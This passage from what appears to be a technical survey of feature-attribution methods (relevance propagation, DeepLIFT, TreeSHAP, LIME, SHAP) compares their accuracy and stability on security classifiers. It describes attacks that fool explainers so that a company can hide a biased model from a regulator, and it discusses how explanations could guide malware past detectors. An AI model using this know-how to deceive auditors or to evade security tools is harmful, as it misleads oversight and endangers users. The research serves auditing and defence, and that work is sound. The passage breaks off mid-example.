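In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) proposed a method that treats the score as a quantity called relevance and passes it back from layer to layer, without using slopes.

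1. Run the network on the input and record the output of every neuron.
2. Give the output neuron a relevance equal to the score f(x).
3. Divide each neuron's relevance Rⱼ among the neurons that feed it. Neuron i's share depends on zᵢⱼ, its output times the weight of its connection to j.
4. Add up what each neuron receives from the layer above, and repeat until the relevance reaches the input features.

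The main constraint, conservation, requires the relevance in every layer to add up to f(x). Many ways of dividing the relevance satisfy it. The simplest gives neuron i the fraction zᵢⱼ/zⱼ of neuron j's relevance, where zⱼ is neuron j's total including the bias, though the bias then absorbs some of the relevance.

This simple division breaks down when the contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 3 and two inputs that contribute 4 and −3.99. The total is 0.01, so the inputs receive 1,200 and −1,197. The epsilon rule, as written in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016), adds a small constant ε to keep the divisor away from zero:

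R(i←j) = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

With ε = 0.5, the inputs receive about 23.5 and −23.5. These values are more sensible, but they add up to only 0.06, so nearly all of the original 3 is lost. A larger ε makes the explanation steadier but worsens conservation. Bach and colleagues also offer a rule that avoids this loss by handling positive and negative contributions separately.

As Bach and colleagues point out, their method doesn't need a second input to compare against, but it may still have an implicit baseline. According to Shrikumar and colleagues, the original rules without the stabiliser give the same result as gradient times input, up to a scaling factor, and gradient times input implicitly uses an all-zero input as its baseline.

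DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced, makes the baseline explicit. It runs the network on both a reference input and the real one, and records how much each neuron's output differs. It then divides the difference in the final score among the features so that their shares add up to exactly that difference. It calculates the shares by giving each connection a multiplier, which is like a slope measured over the whole step from reference to input. In the levelled-off example, x moves from 0 to 2 and the score from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 0.5 and x gets the full credit of 1. DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass, whereas integrated gradients need a gradient at every point on the line.

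The drawback of both layer-by-layer methods is that the answer can depend on how the network is wired. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with two small networks. For inputs that aren't negative, they compute

- f = ReLU(x1 − 1 − x2)
- g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − x2)

The functions f and g always give the same output. At the input (3,1), with a reference of (0,0), DeepLIFT assigns 1.5 and −0.5 to the features of f, but 2 and −1 to the features of g. Integrated gradients give 1.5 and −0.5 for both. Two training runs could in principle arrive at the same function with different weights, and DeepLIFT could then explain the same decision in two ways.

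### TreeSHAP

A decision tree has no useful slopes, but it has only a few possible outcomes. The lender's formula is a small tree whose first split tests x1. For existing customers, the tree then splits on x2 and ends at a leaf (an end point) worth 3 or 0. For newcomers, it splits on x3 and ends at a leaf worth 2 or 0.

The Saabas method, an obvious way to explain a tree's output, follows the input down the tree and credits the feature tested at each split with the change in the expected score. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) shows that this method can give a feature less credit when the model relies on it more. In the paper's first tree, a patient's risk is 80 with both fever and cough and 0 otherwise. The average is 20, and the tree tests for fever first. For a patient with both symptoms, the method gives 20 to fever and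 40 to cough. The second tree adds 10 to the risk of anyone with a cough, and tests for cough first because it now matters more. The method then gives cough only 25, and the drop is due entirely to the order of the splits.

Shapley values avoid this by averaging over all orders, and they give cough 30 in the first tree and 35 in the second. The usual obstacle is the number of feature sets. TreeSHAP, the algorithm that Lundberg and colleagues propose, starts from a simple way to find the tree's expected output when only the features in a set S are known:

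1. At a split on a feature in S, follow the branch that the input takes.
2. At a split on any other feature, go down both branches. Average the results, weighting each branch by the number of training examples that went down it.

Doing this separately for every set would take time proportional to T·L·2^M, where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree and M the number of features. TreeSHAP sends all the sets down the tree together. At each split it keeps track of the proportion of sets that flow into each branch, separately for each size of set, because the Shapley formula weights sets by size. When it reaches a leaf, it only has to credit the features tested on the way there. The time is proportional to

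T·L·D²

where D is the maximum depth of a tree. The attributions for the separate trees simply add up.

For 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features, T·L·D² is about 100 million, while T·L·2^M is about 10³⁶. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from a model of that size in 0.08 seconds. The faster formula doesn't include M, so the method can handle thousands of features if the trees are shallow. The result is exact for the chosen treatment of absent features, so a second run gives the same answer.

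That treatment still involves an assumption. Suppose the lender's training examples divided evenly at every split. With nothing known about A, the tree's expected score is 1.25, and TreeSHAP gives A the values 0.375, 1.125 and 0.25, which add up to the remaining 1.75. The Shapley values from the baseline (0,0,0) were 0.5, 1.5 and 1.0. The credit for missing references falls from 1.0 to 0.25 because TreeSHAP compares A with a mixture of applicants, many of whom also have missing references.

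The branch counts can also give the wrong weights. For example, most people with missed payments may be newcomers. If x2 is known and x1 isn't, TreeSHAP still weights the first split by the share of newcomers among all applicants, so it doesn't calculate a true average over plausible values. Sundararajan and Najmi found the assumption about how features are distributed unclear and asked Lundberg, who replied that the features follow "the distribution generated by the tree".

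Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, add an option that treats absent features as independent of the known ones. It compares the input with each of R reference examples and averages the results. This takes time proportional to T·R·L. If (0,0,0) were the only reference, A would get 0.5, 1.5 and 1.0 again.

A true average over plausible values can give credit to features the model ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict the progress of diabetes, and the model ignored seven of its ten features. Shapley values based on averages over matching patients in the training data still gave those seven some credit, because they correlate with features the model does use. Changing them would not change the model's prediction. TreeSHAP gives zero credit to any feature that none of the model's splits test.

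### GradientSHAP and the rest of the family

GradientSHAP uses several baselines to explain a neural network. It draws them at random, usually from the training data, computes attributions with integrated gradients for each, and averages the results, as Bhusal, Shin and colleagues (2023) explain in *SoK: Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics*. The user no longer has to defend one baseline, but the attributions again depend on random sampling. DeepSHAP does the same with DeepLIFT, and according to *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), this approximates the Shapley values.

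The approximation can be rough because DeepSHAP inherits DeepLIFT's dependence on how the network arranges its operations. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the product x1·x2·x3 with every feature at 1 and a baseline of zeros. The Shapley values are a third each. If the network multiplies x1 by x2 first and then by x3, DeepSHAP gives x1 and x2 a quarter each and x3 a half.

So KernelSHAP is model-agnostic but TreeSHAP, GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP are not, although SHAP as a whole is often described that way. The variants also differ in how they represent an absent feature, so a prediction's SHAP values are hard to interpret without knowing which variant produced them and what it compared the input with.

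Sundararajan and Najmi also found a gap in the theorem that is supposed to show that only Shapley values have local accuracy, missingness and consistency. A method that adds the features in one fixed order and credits each with the change it causes when added also has all three properties, yet it gives all of x1·x2·x3 to whichever feature comes last. The theorem also needs symmetry, the condition that features that play the same role get the same credit.

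### "Model-agnostic" within one family

A method can be called model-agnostic even if it works for only one family of models. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) describe *GNNExplainer* as the first general, model-agnostic method for explaining graph neural networks. These networks classify things joined by links (nodes), such as people in a social network or atoms in a molecule. In each layer, every node receives messages from its neighbours, combines them, and updates its description.

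GNNExplainer looks for a small part of the graph, and a few features of its nodes, that are enough to keep the network's prediction. Trying every possible part would take too long, so the method gives each link a number between 0 and 1, called a mask, and adjusts the masks by gradient descent (repeated small steps down the slope of an error measure). The error is low if the network still makes its original prediction from the masked graph, and a penalty discourages large explanations. The method then drops the links with low values. On molecules, Ying and colleagues found that it picked out recognisable structures, such as rings and NO₂ groups.

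GNNExplainer is agnostic in that it works on any graph neural network built from those three steps, whatever the details of each step, but it doesn't work on a decision tree or an ordinary image classifier. It also needs the model's gradients, so *Rethinking the Trigger-injecting Position in Graph Backdoor Attack* (Xu, Abad and Picek, 2023) assumes an attacker who can obtain them. If "model-agnostic" means using only inputs and outputs, GNNExplainer is model-specific.

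### What these methods require

| Method | Models it fits | What it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients, integrated gradients | Neural networks and other models with slopes | Gradients |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Models made of suitable layers | Weights and the output of every neuron |
| DeepLIFT | Neural networks | The same, for the input and a reference |
| TreeSHAP | Trees and sets of trees | Splits, leaf values and branch counts |
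| GradientSHAP | Neural networks | Gradients, plus a set of baselines |
| GNNExplainer | Graph neural networks | Gradients |

All of these methods require white-box access, or at least a service that returns gradients. Some work on only some models within a family. Bhusal and colleagues note that Grad-CAM, a popular method for highlighting the important regions of a picture, works only on convolutional networks, which are designed for images, whereas security products mostly use other types. Layer-wise relevance propagation is more flexible, and Bach and colleagues also applied it to older image classifiers that weren't neural networks. Their heat maps suggested that blue sky counted towards the label "aeroplane". But the method's rules don't fit some layers, which need an approximation.

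Gradients don't work for trees at all. Suppose the lender's tree splits applicants by whether x2 is above 0.5. Moving A's x2 from 1 to 0.9 doesn't change the score, so the slope is zero. The slopes for x1 and x3 are zero too, so the gradient at A is (0, 0, 0), even though removing the missed payments would cut the score from 3 to 0. That whole change happens in a jump at 0.5, where the slope is undefined. Feng and colleagues mention an attempt to extend integrated gradients to models with jumps, but it just uses Shapley values at the jumps. An attacker who wants gradients for a set of trees therefore has to take them from a substitute model, as Rosenberg and colleagues did.

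## Which kind of explanation is more accurate and harder to mislead?

Methods that read a model's internals calculate what query-only methods estimate, so they should give better explanations. Warnecke and colleagues tested this on computer security classifiers by comparing three query-only methods (LIME, KernelSHAP and LEMNA) with three that read a neural network's internals (plain gradients, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation). LEMNA resembles LIME but is designed for security applications, and it fits a weighted mixture of linear models instead of one.

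### Four classifiers and six criteria

Warnecke and colleagues rebuilt four detectors from the literature, all of them neural networks.

| System | What it detects | What it reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | Android malware | Thousands of yes-or-no features, such as requested permissions | 98.0% |
| Mimicus+ | Malicious PDF files | 135 yes-or-no features of the document's structure | 99.4% |
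| DAMD | Android malware | The app's raw instructions, sometimes more than 500,000 of them | 94.9% |
| VulDeePecker | Vulnerabilities in source code | Snippets of 50 tokens (words and symbols) | 90.8% |

They judged the explanation methods by six criteria. An explanation should pick out the features that matter to the model (descriptive accuracy) and give most of the others scores near zero (sparsity). A method should also give a usable explanation for every input (completeness), give the same one each time (stability), work quickly (efficiency) and be hard to manipulate (robustness).

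### Descriptive accuracy

Nobody knows the correct explanation of a large network's decision, so Warnecke and colleagues measured accuracy indirectly.

1. Explain a prediction and rank the features by relevance.
2. Remove the k most relevant features. For most systems this means setting them to zero. In DAMD, an instruction that does nothing replaces each removed instruction.
3. Record the network's new score for the class it originally predicted.
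4. Repeat for larger and larger k, average over many inputs, and calculate the area under the resulting curve.

If the explanation found the right features, the score drops quickly and the area is small, so lower numbers are better.

| Method | Access | Drebin+ | Mimicus+ | DAMD | VulDeePecker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Internals | 0.446 | 0.206 | 0.499 | 0.574 | 0.431 |
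| Relevance propagation | Internals | 0.474 | 0.213 | 0.504 | 0.625 | 0.454 |
| LIME | Queries | 0.580 | 0.257 | 0.919 | 0.571 | 0.582 |
| Gradients | Internals | 0.472 | 0.213 | 0.858 | 0.856 | 0.600 |
| LEMNA | Queries | 0.656 | 0.405 | 0.983 | 0.764 | 0.702 |
| KernelSHAP | Queries | 0.891 | 0.565 | 0.966 | 0.869 | 0.823 |

Warnecke and colleagues recommend integrated gradients and relevance propagation, and the averages support this recommendation. On DAMD, only these two methods' top features had much effect on the network's decision. On VulDeePecker, however, LIME did better than relevance propagation and about as well as integrated gradients. Plain gradients did so badly on VulDeePecker that LIME has a slightly better average. KernelSHAP has the worst average, although Rosenberg and colleagues found that it guided their evasion attack about as well as white-box methods.

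LIME and LEMNA also used only 500 altered copies of each input, a tenth of the number Ribeiro and colleagues used for LIME. That is very few for an app with hundreds of thousands of instructions, so LIME would probably do better with more copies.

Because the test removes features by setting them to zero, it favours methods that measure baseline contribution from a baseline of zeros over methods that measure neighbourhood sensitivity. The lender's model is an example. For applicant A, who scores 3, Shapley values and integrated gradients both rank missed payments first, missing references second and customer status third. Removing the features in that order lowers the score to 0 and keeps it there. The plain gradient ranks customer status second. Removing missed payments and then customer status turns A into a newcomer with missing references, and the score goes back up to 2. The gradient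 therefore appears less accurate on this test, even though it correctly describes what happens if one feature of A changes.

### Sparsity, completeness and stability

White-box methods also gave sparser explanations. Warnecke and colleagues rescaled the weights to run from −1 to 1 and measured how tightly they cluster around zero, with 1 as the best score. Integrated gradients averaged 0.886, relevance propagation 0.873 and plain gradients 0.867, against 0.772 for LIME, 0.757 for KernelSHAP and 0.612 for LEMNA. For one malicious app, relevance propagation gave a weight above 0.2 to 14 instructions, few enough for an analyst to check by hand, while LEMNA did so for 2,048.

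Completeness is a problem for query-only methods when nearly all the altered copies get the same label. Warnecke and colleagues found that an explanation could sometimes work if 5% of the copies got the opposite label. Fewer than a third of the harmless apps in Drebin+ reached that level, and fewer than a tenth of those in DAMD. A few features are enough to make an app look malicious, whereas many features make it look harmless, so deleting features at random rarely changes a harmless app's label to malicious. For one harmless app, KernelSHAP gave every feature a weight of zero.

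This matters less to someone trying to get malware past a scanner, because they want explanations of malicious inputs. Across the four systems, 94.8% to 99.8% of the malicious or vulnerable inputs reached the 5% level. ABLE, which samples close to the decision boundary, should also avoid the problem for harmless inputs.

The two kinds of method differ most in stability. Warnecke and colleagues ran each method three times on the same inputs and compared the top ten features, or the top 50 for DAMD. The white-box methods don't sample randomly, and they returned the same features every time. On the three systems other than DAMD, two runs of LIME shared 45% to 48% of their top features. On DAMD, two runs of LIME shared 4%, or about two features out of 50, and two runs of KernelSHAP shared less than 1%.

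### Run times and substitute models

The table gives the average time per explanation in seconds, on an ordinary processor.

| Method | Drebin+ | Mimicus+ | DAMD | VulDeePecker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.0081 | 0.0000078 | 0.011 | 0.00076 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.0084 | 0.0000017 | 0.013 | 0.029 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.000054 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| LIME | 0.031 | 0.028 | 0.74 | 0.030 |
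| KernelSHAP | 9.1 | 0.43 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| LEMNA | 4.6 | 2.6 | 690 | 6.1 |

The times for white-box methods on Mimicus+ are tiny because these methods can explain the whole dataset in one batch. The times for query-only methods such as LIME leave out making the altered copies and running the classifier on them, so LIME's lower times than integrated gradients on Drebin+ and VulDeePecker understate how long it takes. Those steps would probably take most of the time for an outsider who has to send every copy over a network.

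For people without white-box access, Warnecke and colleagues recommend either LIME or a substitute model. They trained substitutes with one, two and three layers on the predictions of the Drebin+ and Mimicus+ networks, then used relevance propagation to explain both the substitutes and the originals. About 70% of the top ten features matched for Drebin+ and about 55% for Mimicus+. They consider this better than query-only methods achieve, but warn that explanations do not transfer reliably between models.

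That partly supports Rosenberg and colleagues' assumption that explanations transfer from a substitute to its target. But the test conditions were favourable, because the substitutes were neural networks imitating very similar neural networks rather than decision trees, and queries were unlimited.

### A later comparison

Bhusal and colleagues compared eight feature-attribution methods on three security tasks: finding anomalies in system logs, detecting malicious PDFs and spotting images manipulated to fool a classifier. They used several measures, including faithfulness (higher is better), the correlation between the weights a method gives to features and the drop in the model's predicted probability when those features change.

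| Method | Access | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Internals | 0.777 |
| GradientSHAP | Internals | 0.746 |
| Occlusion | Queries | 0.676 |
| Gradient times input | Internals | 0.668 |
| DeepLIFT | Internals | 0.667 |
| LIME | Queries | 0.217 |
| KernelSHAP | Queries | 0.171 |
| Gradients | Internals | 0.105 |

Integrated gradients come first again, and LIME and KernelSHAP are far behind. But occlusion, which replaces one feature at a time with a baseline value and records the change in the output, needs only queries and does as well as DeepLIFT. Plain gradients come last despite their access to the network. What a method measures seems to matter at least as much as its access to the network. Plain gradients are the only method in the table that measures the effect of a tiny change to a feature, which is a poor predictor of the effect of removing it.

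Bhusal and colleagues still gave occlusion their lowest overall rating. Its top ten features for malicious PDFs included none of the recognised signs of malware that other methods found. The network may be part of the reason. Warnecke and colleagues found that all four of their systems relied on features unrelated to security, such as the number of US-letter-sized boxes in a PDF, which Mimicus+ used. An accurate explanation of such a network should include those features, and occlusion's list does include the letter-sized boxes.

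Expert opinion isn't a reliable test of accuracy. Bhusal and colleagues interviewed a malware specialist with more than ten years of experience, who wanted to keep only methods, such as integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, that ranked the average position of a PDF's images as the most important feature. That would rule out LIME, which ranked a count of JavaScript elements first. Yet Warnecke and colleagues found JavaScript in 88% of the malicious PDFs in their dataset and only about 6% of the harmless ones.

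### How often do methods disagree?

Methods often disagree about the same input. In one test, Bhusal and colleagues used several methods to explain why a network had flagged a sequence of ten log events as an anomaly. Plain gradients, gradient times input and DeepLIFT all gave the most weight to the first event. Other methods treated that event as evidence against an anomaly, and integrated gradients, LIME and occlusion gave the most weight to a different type of event. A specialist in log analysis was surprised that the first event ranked highly.

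Warnecke and colleagues give an example from the VulDeePecker dataset in which code copies too much data into a small block of memory. Integrated gradients highlighted the command that fills the source with characters. LIME highlighted the command that copies the data, and treated the fill command as evidence that the code was safe. Across the dataset, each of the six methods produced a different list of the ten most important features.

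How much the methods disagree depends heavily on which ones are compared. In the top-ten lists that Bhusal and colleagues give for a set of malicious PDFs, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT share all ten features. Integrated gradients shares six features with KernelSHAP and only one with LIME.

Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because the methods measure different quantities, as applicant A's missing references showed. But about half of LIME's top features change from one run to the next, so a good part of its disagreement with other methods must be noise.

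### Models that recognise the explainer's queries

So far the errors have been accidental, but people can also falsify explanations on purpose.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, tampered with the model. They imagine a company that wants to use a discriminatory classifier and has to let a regulator query it. LIME and KernelSHAP query the model on altered inputs that often look nothing like real ones, so the company can tell when somebody is running an explanation method. The model it deploys has three parts:

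- a biased classifier f, which makes the real decisions
- a harmless classifier ψ, which ignores race and gender
- a detector, which guesses whether an input is real

If the detector classifies the input as real, the model returns f's answer. Otherwise, it returns ψ's. Slack and colleagues trained the detector, a forest of 100 decision trees, on real records and altered copies of them.

They tested this on data about criminal defendants (COMPAS), crime rates in American communities, and German loan applicants. The biased classifier used only race on the first two datasets and only gender on the third. The harmless classifier used a single decoy feature. The table shows how often the attack pushed the sensitive feature out of first place in the explanation, and how often the model still made the same decisions as the biased classifier on real records.

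| Dataset | LIME fooled | KernelSHAP fooled | Same decisions (LIME attack) | Same decisions (KernelSHAP attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 100% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 100% | 80% |

LIME is easier to fool than KernelSHAP. Deceiving LIME changes none of the company's intended decisions, whereas deceiving KernelSHAP changes up to a quarter of them. When the harmless classifier used two decoys, the attack's success rate against KernelSHAP fell to 67% on COMPAS and 71% on Communities and Crime. Slack and colleagues attribute this to local accuracy, which requires the weights to add up to a fixed total. When no single feature accounts for the output, KernelSHAP therefore spreads the credit across several features, including race.

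The attack depends on a good detector. LIME resists it until the detector's F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) reaches about 0.8, and then fails almost completely. KernelSHAP starts to fail at around 0.45, but more gradually. Changing the width of LIME's kernel makes no difference. However, a model built to mislead LIME doesn't mislead KernelSHAP, so a regulator who uses both is more likely to notice the attack.

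A similar deception works on some counterfactual explanations. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained models for which two groups of people appear to need equally large changes to get a better outcome. If the company secretly makes a small adjustment to the favoured group's records, the changes that group needs become 2.3 to 20 times smaller. The attack works on search methods that improve a score step by step and can stop at different solutions. Growing Spheres instead samples random points in widening shells, so it may not be vulnerable to the same attack.

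In principle, the owner of a malware scanner could use the trick from 2020 against attackers, by giving misleading answers to queries that look like LIME's. Access to the model's internals might not fully protect an attacker from being misled. Slack and colleagues leave open whether gradient-based methods can be fooled in the same way, and the integrated gradients method also evaluates the model at points that may not resemble real data, since they lie between the baseline and the input.

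### Defences against such models

The most direct defence is to query the model on inputs realistic enough that the detector can't tell them from real data. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, describe several methods that do this and reduce the effect of the attack. Neighborhood SHAP compares the input with similar real records, and EMaP alters inputs only in ways that preserve the overall shape of the data. CLIME requires an expert to write rules by hand about which inputs are possible, and it works only for categorical features.

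Carmichael and Scheirer's own defence leaves LIME and SHAP as they are and checks the model's answers.

1. The regulator collects real records independently of the company and gets the model's decision on each.
2. For every later query, the regulator finds the most similar records in that collection.
3. If the model's answer differs from its answers on those records, the query counts as abnormal. The more they differ, the more abnormal it is.
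4. If the explanation method's queries are abnormal much more often than ordinary records are, the company is probably cheating.

The same check on individual queries helps the regulator repair the explanation. Carmichael and Scheirer report that, for both LIME and SHAP, it revealed the features the company had tried to hide. The check works even if the model returns only labels. But the regulator needs a good collection of real records, and an unrealistic query may have no close neighbours to compare it with.

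In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) propose a simpler method that multiplies each feature's LIME weight by its SHAP value. They reproduced the original attack on COMPAS and found that the combined explanation remained accurate until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, then worsened only gradually. But they tested it only against detectors built for LIME or SHAP separately, and acknowledge that a detector built for the combination would be a fairer test. Multiplying also loses information about direction, since two negative weights give a positive product.

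### Hand-picked comparison data

A company can also make SHAP's results misleading without changing the model, by choosing which inputs to use for comparison. A lender that wanted to hide its use of customer status could compare applicant A only with existing customers. The weight of customer status would fall from 0.5 to 0, and every number the lender reported would still be correct.

In *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) made this hard to detect. In their scenario, an auditor knows that a model gives two groups different outcomes and wants to find out how much of the gap is due to a sensitive feature such as gender. The auditor can query the model and has its outputs for everyone in the company's dataset, but for privacy reasons the company hands over full records for only a sample of people from each group.

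The company picks one group's sample honestly. For the other group, it gives each person a weight, and people with larger weights are more likely to end up in the sample. It chooses the weights to minimise

(size of the sensitive feature's Shapley value) + λ·(distance between the weighted and true distributions of the model's outputs)

A larger λ keeps the sample closer to the truth but hides less of the bias. The company tries many values of λ and picks the one that hides the most bias while keeping the chance of being caught by the auditor's statistical tests below 10%.

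Laberge and colleagues carried out 46 such attacks with samples of 200 people. The sensitive feature's Shapley value typically shrank by about 90% on COMPAS and a bank's marketing data, and by about 50% on census income data and Communities and Crime. The auditor's tests consistently failed to detect the attacks. An earlier attack of this type generated new records instead of selecting real ones, and the same tests detected it every time.

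These figures describe Shapley values averaged over groups of people, so they do not show how far a company could distort the explanation of one person's result. Laberge and colleagues tell auditors to be sceptical but do not test a defence. The obvious defence is for the auditor to draw the sample, but the company in this scenario would refuse on privacy grounds.

### Small changes to the input

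A different weakness of gradient-based explanations is that whoever supplies the input can alter them. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) changed pictures too slightly for people to see. The network gave the same label, but the explanation highlighted different parts of the picture. Their attack changes the original picture in up to 300 small steps. Each step changes the pixels in the direction that alters the explanation most, within a fixed limit per pixel. The attack then returns the picture whose explanation changed most, out of those that kept their label.

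One study tested plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Even after adding random noise of the same size as the attacks, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels were still in the top 1,000, and the deliberate attacks changed the explanations far more. In one example, the explanation for a picture of a lorry moved to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients were the hardest of the three to manipulate.

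The cause is the network's curvature. If H is the matrix of the score's second derivatives, a small change δ in the input changes the gradient by about H·δ. A linear model has no curvature, so its gradient is the same everywhere and the attack can't work. In a curved model with thousands of inputs, many tiny changes can add up to a large change in the gradient. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the new explanation is still correct for the altered picture, because the network does respond to different pixels there, so a more careful explanation method would not necessarily help. They suggest changing the network instead, by limiting its curvature during training or rounding its inputs to a small number of levels, but they did not test either defence.

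The attack also requires access to the network's internals, whereas the one in *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) requires only the model's predictions and explanations and changes the image in a single step.

1. Find the class that the model considers second most likely for the picture. For a dog, this might be "cat".
2. Take the picture that the model most confidently assigns to that class, and get its explanation.
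3. Select the most important pixels in that explanation, for instance the top 10%.
4. Blend those pixels faintly into the original picture.

Pesce and colleagues added up how much every pixel's weight changed, as a percentage of the original total. They used DeepSHAP explanations, the top 10% of pixels and a blend with 6% of the second picture. On a vision transformer (a type of image network), the explanation changed by 109%, compared with 56% for random noise. On ResNet-18, an older type of network, it changed by 53%, compared with 50% for noise. Both models' confidence in their original labels changed by less than three percentage points.

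The attack is effective against the transformer, but against ResNet-18 it is hardly better than noise, and slightly worse with fewer pixels. The results for noise may be more worrying, since they suggest that an explanation can change by half without an attack. Pesce and colleagues propose retraining models on the altered pictures as a possible defence, but leave this to future work.

All of these results on altered inputs come from images, where every pixel can change slightly. Warnecke and colleagues point out that many security classifiers use yes-or-no features, which can't change by a small amount, and that altering a program's instructions may stop it from working. They conclude that none of the six methods is robust, but that the known attacks would need more work to apply to malware detectors.

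## Why does an attack on one input need an explanation of that input?

In an evasion attack, the attacker has one input, such as a malicious program, and wants to know which of its features to change to flip the classifier's decision. Even an accurate explanation helps only if it describes the classifier's decision on that input.

### The smallest change that flips a decision

Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019), in *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's task as an optimisation problem:

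minimise ‖x′ − x‖ such that f(x′) ≠ f(x) and x′ is in C(x)

Here x is the original input, x′ is the altered input, f gives the label, and C(x) is the set of alterations the attacker can make. For the lender's applicants, C(x) excludes any change to x1. Attackers prefer small changes because every change takes effort and may stop a program from working or make it look suspicious.

If all features are yes-or-no, the size of a change is the number of features that differ. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies how hard it is to decide whether flipping at most k features can change the label. A computer can do this quickly for linear models and decision trees. For neural networks with ReLU units the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast method that always works, and most computer scientists believe there isn't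 one.

This limits how much any explanation can help an attacker. If a quickly computed ranking always put the right features first, the attacker could solve the problem by changing the top k. For a neural network, then, a quickly computed explanation may identify the right features for most inputs, but probably can't for all.

### How averages hide interactions

Two features interact if the effect of one depends on the value of the other. In the lender's model, clearing the missed payments lowers the score by 3·x1 and supplying the missing references lowers it by 2·(1 − x1), so both effects depend on x1. The table compares the average effects over all eight possible inputs with the effects for the two applicants.

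| | Changing x2 (missed payments) | Changing x3 (missing references) |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in score | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Applicant A | 3 → 0 | 3 → 3 |
| Applicant B | 2 → 2 | 2 → 0 |

An attacker who follows a global ranking based on the averages would change x2. That gets A the loan but not B, who needs to change x3. The lender refuses four of the eight possible inputs, and changing x2 gets only two of those four approved.

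B could continue down the ranking, change x3 as well, and get the loan with two changes when one would have been enough. With a ranking of 2,381 features, an attacker could waste many more changes and may run out of ones that leave the program working.

The direction of an effect can also vary. Being an existing customer raises the score by 3 for someone whose only problem is missed payments, and lowers it by 2 for someone whose only problem is missing references. On average it raises the score by 0.5, which is wrong for both people.

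A single curve of a feature's average effect can hide differences between inputs. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013), Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues proposed drawing a separate curve for each input to show how its prediction changes with the feature. In an example from *RHALE* (2023), a model multiplies two features, one of which averages zero. The other feature's average effect is therefore zero, although it changes the output on individual inputs.

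*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) measures how strongly a feature interacts with others by how much its effect varies across inputs. In a simple version of this measure, the standard deviation of the change in the lender's score is 1.5 for x2 and 1.0 for x3, each as large as the average change for that feature. The standard deviation would be zero if the features did not interact.

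An explanation can also cover a region of inputs, which is broader than a single input but narrower than the whole dataset. *Effector* (2024) is a software package that splits the inputs into regions where interactions are weak and describes each region separately. For the lender, two regions are enough, existing customers and newcomers, so an attacker who knew this would not need a new explanation for every applicant. The attacker needs an explanation that fits the input's region, and explaining each input separately is the safe choice when the regions are unknown or too numerous to list.

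### The linear exception

A linear model has no interactions. Its score is

f(x) = b + w₁·x₁ + … + wₙ·xₙ

and changing feature i by an amount Δ changes the score by wᵢ·Δ, whatever the other features are. One list of weights therefore serves every input. Barceló and colleagues' method for linear models with yes-or-no features uses this directly. For an input that the attacker wants to push below the threshold:

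1. Give each feature the importance wᵢ if its current value is 1, and −wᵢ if it is 0.
2. Flip the k features with the highest positive importance.
3. If the label hasn't changed, no set of k flips can change it.

The attacker has to know the input's values, because a feature that is already 0 can't be removed. The input also determines how many changes are necessary. However, the attacker doesn't need a new explanation of the model.

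*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) gives an example with real loan data and a simulated lender that used logistic regression, a linear model. SHAP ranked loan size first for all four refused applications shown in the paper. One of them would have been approved if the loan had been reduced by $16,122, to the average. Raising that applicant's income to the average would have worked only in combination with other changes.

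Even some neural networks come close to this exception. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes a shallow network trained to judge whether film reviews were positive. The network behaved almost linearly, so a given word contributed about the same amount regardless of context. An attacker could probably attack such a network effectively with one global list of word weights.

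### Two meanings of "local"

An explanation of the right input can still mislead an attacker. Applicant A's missing references (x3) have a baseline contribution of 1.0 but a neighbourhood sensitivity of 0, and A needs the sensitivity to judge whether changing x3 alone would affect the output.

Sources use the term "local" differently. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivity methods "local" and baseline methods "global", although both explain a single input. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls both local and treats the size of the change to the input as a separate matter.

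Even in a linear model, ranking inputs by their contribution to the output can give the opposite order from ranking them by how sensitive the output is to each one. Ancona and colleagues imagine two investments, of $100,000 and $1,000, that grow to 1.05 and 10 times their original value. The first contributes $105,000 to the final capital and the second only $10,000. But another dollar would be better invested in the second, where it would become $10 instead of $1.05.

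Decision thresholds cause further trouble. Fernández-Loría and colleagues consider an input (1,1,1) and the score

A1 + A2 + 10·A1·A3 + 10·A2·A3

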